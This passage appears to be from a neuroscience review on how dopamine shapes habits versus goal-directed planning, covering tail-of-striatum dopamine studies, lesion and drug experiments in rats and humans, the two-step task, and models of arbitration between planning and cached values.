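The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice left the central port, on trials when the sound favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice increasingly favoured that side. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, so it did not push them there directly. Stimulating the tail at the outcome had no effect, and mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation. When mice chose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum made them favour the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail did not.

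#### Why two controllers learn faster

A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which ones earn rewards. In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, a controller trained only on action prediction errors kept choosing at random, while one trained on reward prediction errors learned the task. The two controllers together learned faster than the reward-based one alone.

The rule for H explains why. If a simulated mouse goes right on half the trials with high tones, H settles at about 0.5 for each side and favours neither. Once the reward-based controller has raised the share of right choices to 80 per cent, H moves towards 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left. This makes the mouse choose correctly even more often, which strengthens H further.

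Real mice behaved similarly. Damage to the tail of the striatum, or to the dopamine neurons that supply it, slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached. When the researchers briefly silenced neurons in the tail at different stages of training, the effect on choices began to grow consistently only after the mice chose correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

In trained mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, but silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. The simulation could reproduce this takeover if the reward-based controller gradually lost its learned action preferences once its errors became small, but the controller would then be a poor back-up. Packard and McGaugh's rats, by contrast, returned to their earlier place strategy when the researchers silenced the caudate. Evidently, control can pass to a simpler system with or without the loss of the older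 knowledge, depending on the task and the regions involved.

It is not yet clear how far this finding extends to other habits. Most research on habitual lever pressing concerns the dorsolateral striatum, and Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to reward in its rear part, just in front of the tail. They excluded eight mice because recordings aimed at the tail had shown reward responses. In six of these mice, they examined the positions of the fibres to confirm that they lay outside the tail.

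Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as air puffs and loud sounds, and propose that it signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, but their stimulation was not aversive. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

### One signal or several?

*Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) compares dopamine in four regions of the same seven mice: the dorsal striatum, the nucleus accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. The mice learned that a tone predicted water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld it after the tone, or delivered a puff of air.

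| Event | Striatal regions | Prefrontal cortex and amygdala |
|---|---|---|
| Water without the tone, compared with water after it | Larger response | No significant difference |
| No water after the tone | Dopamine fell | Dopamine rose |
| Puff of air | Dopamine rose | Dopamine rose |

Bouchard and colleagues modelled each dopamine response as a mixture of reward prediction error and the physical intensity of the event. Reward prediction error had more weight in the two striatal regions than in the prefrontal cortex or amygdala, while intensity had a similar weight in all four. Dopamine increased with the amount of water in every region, but less consistently outside the striatum. Random fluctuations before any event tended to occur together in the two striatal regions, as did those in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

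The measure of intensity is rough, because the researchers had to assume that an air puff was a stronger stimulus than a drop of water. A missing drop has no physical intensity, so intensity cannot easily explain why dopamine rose in the prefrontal cortex when no water came, though surprise might. The regional difference still appeared in a version of the model that no longer treated air puffs as negative reward prediction errors.

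These recordings are evidence against the idea that dopamine carries the same signal to the whole brain. They do not show that prefrontal dopamine trains model-based planning, because the task did not require the mice to learn how one state leads to another.

The best evidence that one dopamine signal supports both model-based and model-free learning comes from sensory preconditioning. Dopamine stimulation can help rats connect neutral cues, and the same striatal sites show prediction errors for both cues and rewards. This does not show that the same neurons carry both errors.

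Greenstreet and colleagues' results support separate dopamine signals, one that teaches an animal which actions lead to reward and another that teaches it to repeat its past actions. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' results point to a different kind of parallel system, in which dopamine trains the basal ganglia but not the cortex. The cortex would learn the structure of a task from errors in predicting what comes next, and the basal ganglia would learn how to act on what the cortex has inferred.

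## What happens to planning when dopamine is raised, lowered or removed?

If dopamine only trained habits, an animal without it could still plan, and extra dopamine would make its behaviour more habitual. Researchers have tested both predictions in rats and people. The rat experiments are better evidence on whether planning and habits depend on dopamine in different parts of the brain, because researchers can remove or add dopamine in a single region, whereas studies in people mostly use drugs that change it throughout the brain.

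### Removing dopamine from the striatum

Researchers usually remove dopamine with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that enters dopamine neurons through the transporters they use to take dopamine back up. Injecting it into a region destroys the dopamine fibres there but spares the region's own neurons.

In *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation*, Faure and colleagues (2005) used this toxin to destroy the pathway that carries dopamine from the substantia nigra to the dorsal striatum. They then gave the rats long training on two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, each with its own signal and food reward. To devalue a reward, they let the rats eat their fill of it.

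Intact rats kept pressing the lever for a reward they no longer wanted, but they pulled the chain less. Only the lever press had become a habit, so whether a habit forms depends on the kind of action as well as the amount of practice. Rats without the dopamine pathway did both less when the reward lost its value, so they had learned what each action earned but had not formed the lever-pressing habit. *Investigating habits*, a 2014 review, also cites evidence that habits require dopamine neurons to fire in bursts.

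The toxin was not confined to the dorsolateral striatum, and the dopamine loss lasted from training to test. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the habit failed to form or failed to take control. It also cannot show which teaching signal the rats lacked, because the toxin would remove both reward prediction errors and action prediction errors.

For the dissertation *Die Rolle von Dopamin in cortico-striatalen Schaltkreisen bei der Steuerung zielgerichteten Verhaltens*, Lex (2010) removed dopamine from the rear dorsomedial striatum of rats. Damage to the neurons of this region makes rats fail both tests of goal-directed action, devaluation and contingency. Rats that had lost only its dopamine pressed at a normal rate and passed the devaluation test, favouring the lever whose food they still wanted. They failed the contingency test, because they kept pressing both levers equally often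 when one of the foods was also given without a press.

Lex suggests that these rats could not learn how often food came without a press. During this training, each press earned food with probability 0.05, and free food came with the same probability each second. If a press is compared with a second without one, the advantage of pressing falls to roughly 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rat that credits the free food to its presses in effect leaves out the subtracted 0.05, so it has no reason to press less.

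The missing information may come from the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with other parts of the cortex. Lex damaged this area on one side of the brain and removed dopamine from the dorsomedial striatum on the other, so that neither side had both areas working. These rats responded normally to devaluation but were less sensitive to the change in contingency. Rats that had only one of these procedures adapted to the change.

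Dopamine in the ventral striatum does not seem necessary for using an outcome's value either. In Lex's study, rats without dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens pressed much less during training, yet they still responded to devaluation. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of trained rats just before the test. The rats still pressed less for the devalued food, and silencing the neurons did not significantly change the size of the difference.

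### Dopamine in the prefrontal cortex

Rats need the prelimbic cortex to acquire goal-directed pressing, but researchers disagree about whether they need dopamine there. Naneix, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *A Role for Medial Prefrontal Dopaminergic Innervation in Instrumental Conditioning*, removed dopamine from either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex before training. All the rats learned to press at a normal rate. Rats without infralimbic dopamine adapted to both devaluation and a change in contingency, but rats without prelimbic dopamine adapted only to devaluation.

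In a second experiment, Naneix and colleagues infused flupenthixol, which blocks both D1 and D2 receptors, into the prelimbic cortex only before the sessions that degraded the contingency. These rats also failed to adapt, although their dopamine was normal when they learned to press the lever. This suggests that they needed prelimbic dopamine to revise what they had learned.

Lex found that rats without prelimbic dopamine pressed less overall but still passed both tests. Lex attributes the disagreement with Naneix and colleagues to differences in method. They gave free food every 10 seconds on average, twice as often as Lex did, so eating may have left less time for pressing. They also gave free food only in the degraded condition and did not run a final test without food. These objections are reasonable, but eating should have reduced pressing in both groups, so it does not readily explain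 why the rats without prelimbic dopamine failed to slow down.

Adding dopamine can restore goal-directed control after long training. In *Bidirectional modulation of goal-directed actions by prefrontal cortical dopamine*, Hitchcott and colleagues (2007) infused dopamine into the ventral part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the infralimbic area. Rats then pressed a lever less if their reward had lost its value and more if it had not. A general change in activity would have moved both groups in the same direction. Infusions into the dorsal part did not have this effect.

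Naneix and colleagues' infralimbic result does not contradict this, because their intact rats were still goal-directed and had no habit to interrupt. The receptor type also matters. According to *Investigating habits*, rats become more sensitive to outcomes after an infralimbic infusion of a drug that blocks D1 receptors, a drug that activates D2 receptors, or dopamine itself. Since dopamine activates both types, its effect in this area may come mainly through D2 receptors.

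| Change in dopamine | Response to devaluation | Response to degraded contingency |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from the dorsal striatum's main supply (Faure) | Kept, even where intact rats had a habit | — |
| Removed from the rear dorsomedial striatum (Lex) | Kept | Lost |
| Removed from the accumbens core (Lex) | Kept | — |
| Removed from the prelimbic cortex (Lex) | Kept | Kept |
| Removed from the prelimbic cortex (Naneix) | Kept | Lost |
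| Removed from the infralimbic cortex (Naneix) | Kept | Kept |
| Added to the ventral medial prefrontal cortex (Hitchcott) | Restored | — |

Extra dopamine can also work against goal-directed control. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats form habits sooner after exposure to amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels. Blocking D1 receptors reversed this effect, whereas blocking D2 receptors strengthened it. Rats given the D1 blocker pressed the lever at half the rate during training but still earned all 120 rewards, so they had as much experience of the food as the others.

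In *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*, Seiler, Cosme and colleagues (2022) trained mice on an interval schedule until some kept seeking a reward despite punishment. Enhancing dopamine signals in the dorsomedial striatum brought on this persistence sooner, and inhibiting them delayed it. This is surprising because the region supports goal-directed action, but the persistence is not necessarily a habit. An animal may put up with punishment because it wants the reward very much.

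### L-DOPA and the two-step task

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, tested 18 healthy men twice, about a week apart. Each man took 150 mg of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, on one day and a placebo on the other. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which was which. About 55 minutes after taking the drug or placebo, the men did 201 trials of the two-step task.

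In 18 men, L-DOPA strengthened the interaction between reward and transition, the sign of model-based control (F = 9.86, p = 0.006). The average change was about 0.74 standard deviations (√(9.86/18)). The model-based weight w rose in 14 of the men. The effect of reward by itself did not change significantly (p = 0.31), so stronger planning explains the rise in w better than weaker model-free control does. However, a modest change in model-free control could have gone undetected in a sample this small.

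The drug changed choices mainly after trials without a reward. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that a missing reward may prompt people to start planning, and that dopamine may make this switch easier. They reject a model-free explanation, in which high dopamine might hide the dips that normally signal a missing reward, so that the learner takes less notice of failures. They reject it because it predicts the same change after common and rare transitions. It should also have altered the learning rate or made choices noisier, and they found no sign of either.

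Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so treating it shows what happens when dopamine is partly restored. *Dopamine selectively remediates 'model-based' reward learning* (Sharp et al., 2016) tested patients on and off their medication. The medication improved model-based but not model-free learning. If dopamine mainly trained cached values, the medication should have helped model-free learning most. People with more model-based learning also did better on a separate test of working memory, so the two abilities may share a mechanism.

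In 2019, Kroemer and colleagues found that L-DOPA reduced model-free control. This differs from Wunderlich and colleagues' result, although both changes shift the balance between the two strategies towards planning. Because w measures only that balance, the same change in w can reflect different effects of dopamine.

L-DOPA might also change how the two strategies work together during learning. In the task used for *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, each vehicle travelled to two destinations, each of which another vehicle could also reach. A person who knows these routes can work backwards from a result to the choice that probably caused it, then give that choice the credit. The study concludes that dopamine improves this backward inference and, through it, model-free learning.

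Such a learner uses a model without planning ahead. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that their result could have a similar explanation, because a model-free system that took account of the transition probabilities as it learned could produce the same choices. Their task cannot distinguish this from planning at the moment of choice.

### Blocking dopamine receptors

In *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism on the trade-off*, Mikus, Korb and colleagues (2022) found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors strengthened planning, whereas it might be expected to weaken planning if more dopamine favours it. They tested 112 healthy people in two sessions, the first without a drug. Before the second, 38 people took 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 receptors, 39 took 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 35 took a placebo.

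This version of the two-step task had no rare transitions. Each trial began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a green planet, and the points available on each planet drifted over time. If the same pair appeared twice in a row, a model-free learner could repeat the choice of a ship that had just earned many points. If the other pair appeared, a person had to know which of its ships flew to the planet that had just given many points.

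Compared with placebo, amisulpride raised the model-based weight by 0.76 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.46. Naltrexone had no clear effect. The amisulpride effect is not directly comparable with Wunderlich and colleagues' similar figure of 0.74, which describes changes within the same people.

The raw choices are less convincing evidence that amisulpride improved planning. When the pair changed, the drug hardly affected how closely people's choices followed the previous points (an estimated change of 0.04 in log-odds per point, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.16). Most of the shift came from trials on which the same pair returned, where the points had less influence under the drug (−0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01). The balance moved towards planning largely because people followed recent rewards less closely when doing so did not require planning.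 Mikus and colleagues used a computational model to separate this shift from a general increase in exploratory or random choices, so the conclusion depends on that model being right.

A D2 blocker can raise dopamine because some D2 receptors are on the neurons that release it. When dopamine binds to these presynaptic receptors, the neurons release less of it, so blocking the receptors increases release. Other D2 receptors are postsynaptic, on the neurons that receive the signal, and blocking those weakens dopamine's effect. Low doses are thought to act mainly on the presynaptic receptors.

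Blood samples gave this account some support. The model-based weight rose about as much in people with low blood levels of amisulpride as in people with high levels, while exploration increased only in the high-level group. Mikus and colleagues suggest that the drug changes the model-based weight through a presynaptic effect and exploration through a postsynaptic one. However, the difference in exploration between the groups was uncertain, and the researchers did not measure dopamine release.

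### Does L-DOPA improve simple reward learning?

It is unclear what L-DOPA does to ordinary reward learning, which makes an increase in model-based choice harder to interpret. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, describe an influential experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues. People who had taken L-DOPA chose the more rewarding option more often and had larger reward prediction errors in the striatum than people who had taken haloperidol, a D2 blocker. But each group had only 13 people, and Wunderlich and colleagues point out that L-DOPA's effect was significant only when compared with haloperidol, not placebo.

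Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to replicate the part of this experiment that involved gains. Each of 31 men did the task after 150 mg of L-DOPA, after 2 mg of haloperidol and after a placebo. They chose between options that paid off 80 or 20 per cent of the time.

| Drug | Choices of the better option | Median response time |
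|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 87.1% | 0.820 seconds |
| L-DOPA | 84.3% | 0.788 seconds |
| Haloperidol | 84.0% | 0.789 seconds |

The men earned about as much under L-DOPA as under haloperidol (p = 0.51), and there was little evidence that L-DOPA changed prediction errors in the brain. The replication used slightly higher doses and left out the original trials with losses and neutral outcomes, which Chakroun and colleagues think probably contributed to the different result.

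L-DOPA and haloperidol both seemed to lower the decision threshold. In the model that Chakroun and colleagues used, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option and responds when the total reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold makes responses faster but less accurate. The estimated reduction was 0.114 for L-DOPA and 0.125 for haloperidol, although the effect of L-DOPA could have been very small. L-DOPA raises dopamine and haloperidol blocks its receptors, but they would have the same effect if the low dose of haloperidol also increased dopamine release. The result shows that dopamine can alter choices without altering what people learn.

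### Three ways dopamine could favour planning

Planning might improve if working memory were better, learning about rewards were faster, or mental effort felt less burdensome. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, examined all three in 100 people. A brain scan measured how quickly each person's striatum made dopamine. The participants then did a learning task in three sessions, after taking a placebo, sulpiride (a D2 blocker) or methylphenidate, which slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline from the gaps between neurons.

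In the task, people learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture. With two pictures, they could remember the last correct answer for each, but with five they had to rely more on gradual learning, because working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly. The researchers compared blocks with different numbers of pictures to estimate how much working memory and gradual learning each contributed.

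People who made dopamine faster in the dorsal caudate relied more on working memory. This association was significant across the three sessions after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.009), but not in the placebo session alone (p = 0.087). Sulpiride reduced reliance on working memory, while methylphenidate, the drug that should raise dopamine most directly, did not change it significantly. These results therefore only partly support the working-memory route.

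Methylphenidate did help gradual learning. Each earlier correct response improved accuracy more under methylphenidate than under placebo (p = 0.004). The evidence from the computational model was less certain. Methylphenidate had no overall effect on the estimated learning rate, and its apparent benefit for people with faster dopamine synthesis was not significant after correction (p = 0.096).

Faster learning would not by itself shift the balance towards planning. In the two-step task, both strategies depend on learning what the second-stage options are worth. The learner in the earlier example starts with no preference, chooses A and wins after a common transition. Doubling its learning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the cached advantage of A from 0.10 to 0.20 and the model-based advantage from 0.04 to 0.08, so planning keeps the same share of the influence. Wunderlich and colleagues also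 found no change in learning rate under L-DOPA, so faster learning is a poor explanation of their result.

The effort explanation fits the drug studies better. Methylphenidate reduced how strongly people learned to count a task's difficulty against it. Mikus and colleagues cite an earlier imaging study in which methylphenidate and 400 mg of sulpiride both made people more willing to exert mental effort. They also found that amisulpride did not improve working memory, so it may have made people more willing to plan without making them better at it. Background dopamine may also signal the average rate of reward, and so how much reward a person loses by spending time thinking. But the effort explanation assumes that planning is effortful, and Feher da Silva and Hare's results suggest that a well-understood task may take less effort to plan.

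These results don't show that Westbrook and colleagues' participants planned more, because the task required them to learn which button went with a picture, not to predict where an action would lead. A planner could use the abilities the study identified, but testing whether people do so would still require measuring those abilities alongside model-based choice under the same drug.

### Why the results conflict

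A drug taken as a pill reaches both the cortex and the striatum, and dopamine can affect each differently. Mikus and colleagues describe a theory in which D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex keep information stable, while D2 receptors make it easier to switch between pieces of information. The two-step task requires both abilities, because a planner has to remember which choice leads where while revising what each destination is worth. L-DOPA could improve one of these abilities and disturb the other.

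The balance between the drugs' presynaptic and postsynaptic effects is also uncertain. Differences in this balance could explain why amisulpride favoured model-based choice while sulpiride, another D2 blocker, reduced reliance on working memory, but the tasks also differed. Lan and Browning describe a study of depressed patients in which a low dose of amisulpride increased the striatum's response to rewards without improving reward learning, so even if such a drug raises dopamine, it may not change behaviour.

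People also start with different amounts of dopamine. Methylphenidate may have increased learning rates more in people who already made dopamine quickly, whereas the earlier imaging study found the largest gains in willingness to exert effort among people with low striatal dopamine. Averaging across people can hide such opposite effects. Patients with Parkinson's disease have far less dopamine than healthy volunteers and take much higher doses of L-DOPA, so the drug could restore planning in patients without improving it in healthy volunteers. Mikus and colleagues report that in one L-DOPA study of healthy people, only those with better working memory became more model-based.

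The drugs are not perfectly selective either. Methylphenidate also raises noradrenaline, amisulpride weakly blocks serotonin receptors, and even 6-hydroxydopamine can destroy noradrenaline neurons.

The rat results show that goal-directed action does not need normal dopamine in every region that supports it. Rats could still use the current value of a food after losing dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum, the prelimbic cortex or the accumbens core. They had more trouble noticing that an action no longer controlled its outcome, at least after dopamine loss in the dorsomedial striatum. Faure and colleagues' experiment suggests that an overtrained action may not become a habit without the dorsal striatum's usual dopamine supply.

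Evidence from people weighs against the prediction that extra dopamine simply strengthens model-free learning. L-DOPA left the model-free effect unchanged in one study and reduced it in another, and medication for Parkinson's disease helped model-based learning. It is much less certain that raising dopamine makes healthy people plan more, or how it would do so. These drug studies did not devalue a reward, so they do not show whether the drugs affect habits.

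## How does the brain settle when planning is worth its cost?

When the cached and model-based values of an action disagree, as they do after outcome devaluation, an animal's choice depends on how much influence each value has. The process that sets this influence is called arbitration, and researchers have proposed several rules for it. Some favour the system likely to be more accurate, while others also count the time and effort of planning.

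### Favouring the more certain system

In Daw and colleagues' 2005 theory, each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. Uncertainty here means how far the estimate might be from the true value, not how random the rewards are. If a lever gives a reward at random half the time and a system has learned this rate exactly, there is no uncertainty in its estimate, even though it can't predict the result of the next press.

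Planning controls behavior early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. Once a planner learns that the tray holds food, it can immediately raise the value of the lever press that leads there, whereas a cached value for the press rises only on later trials. In the simulations, both systems started with equal uncertainty, but the planner's uncertainty fell faster.

Training never removes all the uncertainty, because both systems give old experiences less weight in case the world has changed. The planner also makes errors as it searches through possible futures, for example by skipping some of them. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Looking up a cached value adds almost no noise, so after long training the cached values can be more certain than the planner's estimates for actions several steps from the reward.

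In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each step of search adds 0.01 to the planner's uncertainty. Evaluating a lever press takes two steps, and evaluating a visit to the food tray takes one.

| Action and stage of training | Planner (ignorance + search noise) | Cache | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early | 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.06 | Planner |
| Lever press, late | 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 | 0.02 | Cache |
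| Tray visit, late | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | 0.02 | Planner |

This pattern matches the Cardiff lesion study, in which devaluation reduced overtrained rats' tray visits but not intact rats' lever presses. However, the fall in tray visits was significant only when the researchers combined the data from intact and lesioned rats. The theory also explains why rats stay goal-directed when they can choose between two actions that earn different foods. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, and having less experience of each reduces the cache's accuracy more than the planner's.

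Daw and colleagues also reinterpret the finding that some rats keep pressing until they have tasted a devalued food again. In their theory, the planner already assigns the food a low value, and tasting it again makes that estimate more certain, so that the planner can take over from the cache. Rats with a disabled habit system should therefore stop pressing without tasting the food again.

But the rule does not explain how habits save effort. Both systems have to finish their calculations before the brain can compare them, so the animal does all the work of planning even when it acts out of habit.

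### Tracking recent errors

In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed that control depends on how reliable each system's predictions have been. The brain can judge this from errors it already uses for learning. Small state prediction errors suggest that the planner's model is good, and small reward prediction errors suggest that the model-free system's cached values are good. Control should therefore shift towards the model-free system when actions start leading to unexpected states, and towards planning when rewards suddenly change but the transitions stay the same.

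Recent errors are a convenient but imperfect measure of accuracy. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its cached value is correctly 0.5. Every press then produces an error of 0.5 or −0.5, although there is nothing left to learn. A rule based only on the size of these errors would treat the cached value as unreliable, whereas Daw and colleagues' rule would treat it as certain.

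Using brain scans, Lee and colleagues found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex (low on the outer side of the frontal lobes) and the frontopolar cortex (at the front) tracked the reliability of both systems. When planning had more control, these regions were less strongly coupled with areas that carry model-free values. They suggested that the arbitrator may work by holding back the model-free system.

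*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) replicated the result in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The two reliability signals were only weakly correlated, so the researchers could tell them apart. Activity there best tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable on each trial. An arbitrator might produce such a signal, but so might a region that tracks a person's general confidence in their next choice.

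A signal for the difference between the model-based and model-free systems would be better evidence that the brain compares them. The 2023 review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* places such a signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, where Miranda and colleagues found many neurons that tracked both model-based and model-free values.

The lateral prefrontal region may also do more than choose between planning and caching. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) examined how people weigh what they learn from others against what they learn for themselves. It found related activity on the right side that overlapped with the region Lee and colleagues identified. None of these scans can show that the region causes shifts in control, because they only record activity.

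### Paying for time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, added the cost of time. In their model, an animal deliberates about an action only if:

expected gain from better information > deliberation time × average reward rate

The right side is the reward the animal could expect to earn in the time it spends thinking. If it has been earning 0.5 units of reward per second, it gives up 1 unit by thinking for two seconds, so an expected gain of 0.6 does not justify the delay. If it has been earning only 0.2 per second, it gives up 0.4, and thinking is worthwhile.

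Better information helps an animal only if it changes the animal's choice. Suppose the cached values are 6 for a left lever and 5 for a right lever, but the right lever's true value is equally likely to be 2.8 or 7.2. If it is 2.8, the animal should choose the left lever anyway. If it is 7.2, the animal should switch to the right lever, which gains it 1.2. The expected gain is half of that, or 0.6. After more training, the animal might have narrowed the right lever's value to either 4.5 or 5.5. The value is still uncertain, but neither possibility is above 6, so the animal would gain nothing by thinking about the right lever.

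Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animal was still deliberating, and it pressed less as soon as the outcome was devalued. With longer training, it stopped deliberating after about 100 trials, and its pressing did not change immediately after devaluation. As the unrewarded test went on, the average reward rate fell towards zero and the cached values of the available actions moved closer together. Time spent deliberating now lost the animal less reward, and deliberating was more useful, so it began to deliberate again. If real animals work this way, overtrained rats should start to hesitate partway through a devaluation test.

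At a choice point in a maze, rats often pause and look back and forth between the options, but they do this less after long training. People's reaction times also fall as they learn a rule and rise again when it is reversed, while the movement itself takes just as long. The model fits these changes better than Daw and colleagues' theory, in which the planner runs on every trial. It fits less well when people have more options. It predicts that each extra option will add the same amount of time to the reaction, but each one adds less than the last.

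The two theories also disagree about which actions become habits. Keramati and colleagues give these predictions for animals after long training:

| Actions available at the same time | Less uncertain system controls | Deliberate if worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different foods of very different value | Goal-directed | Habit |
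| Two actions, same food | Either | Goal-directed |

Existing experiments supported the predictions in the first two rows, but Keramati and colleagues knew of none that had tested the others. In their model, an animal keeps deliberating between two equally valuable actions because a small correction to either value could change its choice. If one food is much better, the cached values are accurate enough for the animal to choose it without deliberating.

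The model's main weakness is its assumption that planning always yields the true values. In an unfamiliar task, planned values may be no more accurate than cached ones, and deliberation wastes time that the animal could spend exploring. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that animals can often learn a good deal about a new place just by looking around.

### Dopamine and the price of time

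Keramati and colleagues adopted an earlier proposal that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate. More background dopamine should then make time seem more valuable and reduce deliberation. In the example above, if the signalled rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5 per second, the animal would no longer deliberate for an expected gain of 0.6. Yet Wunderlich and colleagues found that L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, increased planning.

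One possible explanation is that time was not the main drawback of planning in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment. *Deciding How To Decide*, by Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, points out that the average reward rate is a suitable measure of what someone gives up by deliberating when a decision takes up all of their time. It does not directly apply to how much working memory to use, or to a resource that makes decisions both better and faster. Wunderlich and colleagues' participants all did the same number of trials, so those who thought a little longer did not lose chances to earn money. But if the brain uses background dopamine as a general measure of the value of time, even when taking longer loses no rewards, L-DOPA should still have discouraged planning.

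L-DOPA might also have changed other parts of the calculation. For example, if it raised the reward the brain expects to lose per second of planning from 0.5 to 0.6, but shortened planning from 2 seconds to 1.5, the total expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.9. L-DOPA could also favour planning by improving working memory or increasing willingness to exert effort. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any result unless researchers measure these effects separately.

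Faster responses and more planning may also be compatible. Placing a higher value on time should lower the decision threshold, as L-DOPA seemed to do in Chakroun and colleagues' task, which required no planning. Dopamine might therefore make people decide faster while increasing the share of their choices that reflects planning. Researchers could test this by giving L-DOPA during a task in which slow responses cost money and measuring both response time and planning.

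### Does planning pay?

If people weigh costs against benefits, they should plan more when planning earns more. The original two-step task is a poor test of this. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated it with a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness in choice, and found almost no relationship between planning and earnings. They identified five reasons:

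- The chances of winning stay between 25 and 75 per cent, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
- These chances change slowly, which gives cached values time to catch up.
- Rare transitions often take a planner to the wrong screen.
- Each screen has two options, so even the worse screen may have a fairly good one.
- A single win or loss reveals little about an option's chance of winning.

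In the simulations, correcting any one of the five flaws made little difference, but correcting all five made the relationship between planning and earnings about 230 times stronger.

Kool and colleagues built these changes into a new task. It has two pairs of spaceships that fly fixed routes, as in Mikus and colleagues' later drug study. Each planet gives between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts change quickly. Only a planner can use what it learns from one pair of ships when choosing between the other two.

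The researchers recruited 406 people online, each for one of two tasks, and analysed data from 381. In the results table, w is the weight of planning in a person's choices.

| Measure | Original task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between w and earnings | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted points per trial at w = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted points per trial at w = 1 | 0.52 | 1.25 |

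In the new task, a pure planner could expect to earn more than twice as much as a purely model-free learner. People also planned more in this task, as a cost-benefit account predicts. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and Kool and colleagues note that the new task's fixed transitions or the possibility of losing points might alone have prompted more planning. The new task may also be easier to understand, because it has no rare transitions for people to misinterpret.

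#### Raising the stakes

A better test is to vary the benefit of planning within the same task. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, published by the same three researchers in 2017, describes two experiments that did this, one with the new task and one with the original. In both, a cue on each trial showed whether the stakes were high or low.

Among the 98 people who did the new task, the median w rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes (p = 0.002). Among the 100 who did the original task, it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but this rise was not significant (p = 0.63). The effect of stakes differed significantly between the tasks (p = 0.014). In both tasks, people more consistently chose the option they valued more when the stakes were high, so those doing the original task had noticed the stakes even though they did not reliably plan more.

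These estimates come from a model in which the stakes could also change the learning rates, the randomness of choices and the tendency to repeat them, so changes in these are unlikely to explain the rise in w. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

The uncertainty rule does not readily explain this result, because multiplying every reward by the same number should not change which system is more certain. A cost-benefit rule does explain it. If high stakes triple the expected gain in the earlier example from 0.6 to 1.8, the gain exceeds the cost of two seconds of thought, which is 1.

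#### Learning that planning is useful

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see a cue that shows how much is at stake. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn from experience how useful planning is. Two groups, 140 students in total, did the spaceship task without being told that the first half differed between them. In those 125 trials, the pair of ships usually changed from one trial to the next for one group and usually stayed the same for the other. Planning is more useful when the pairs alternate, because people then have to apply what they learned with one pair to the other. Both groups then did 125 trials in which the pairs alternated half the time.

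In this second half, the mean w was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent alternation and 0.67 in the group that had seen frequent repetition, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (one-sided test, p < 0.01). Both groups were now doing the same task, so the difference must have come from what they had learned or practised earlier.

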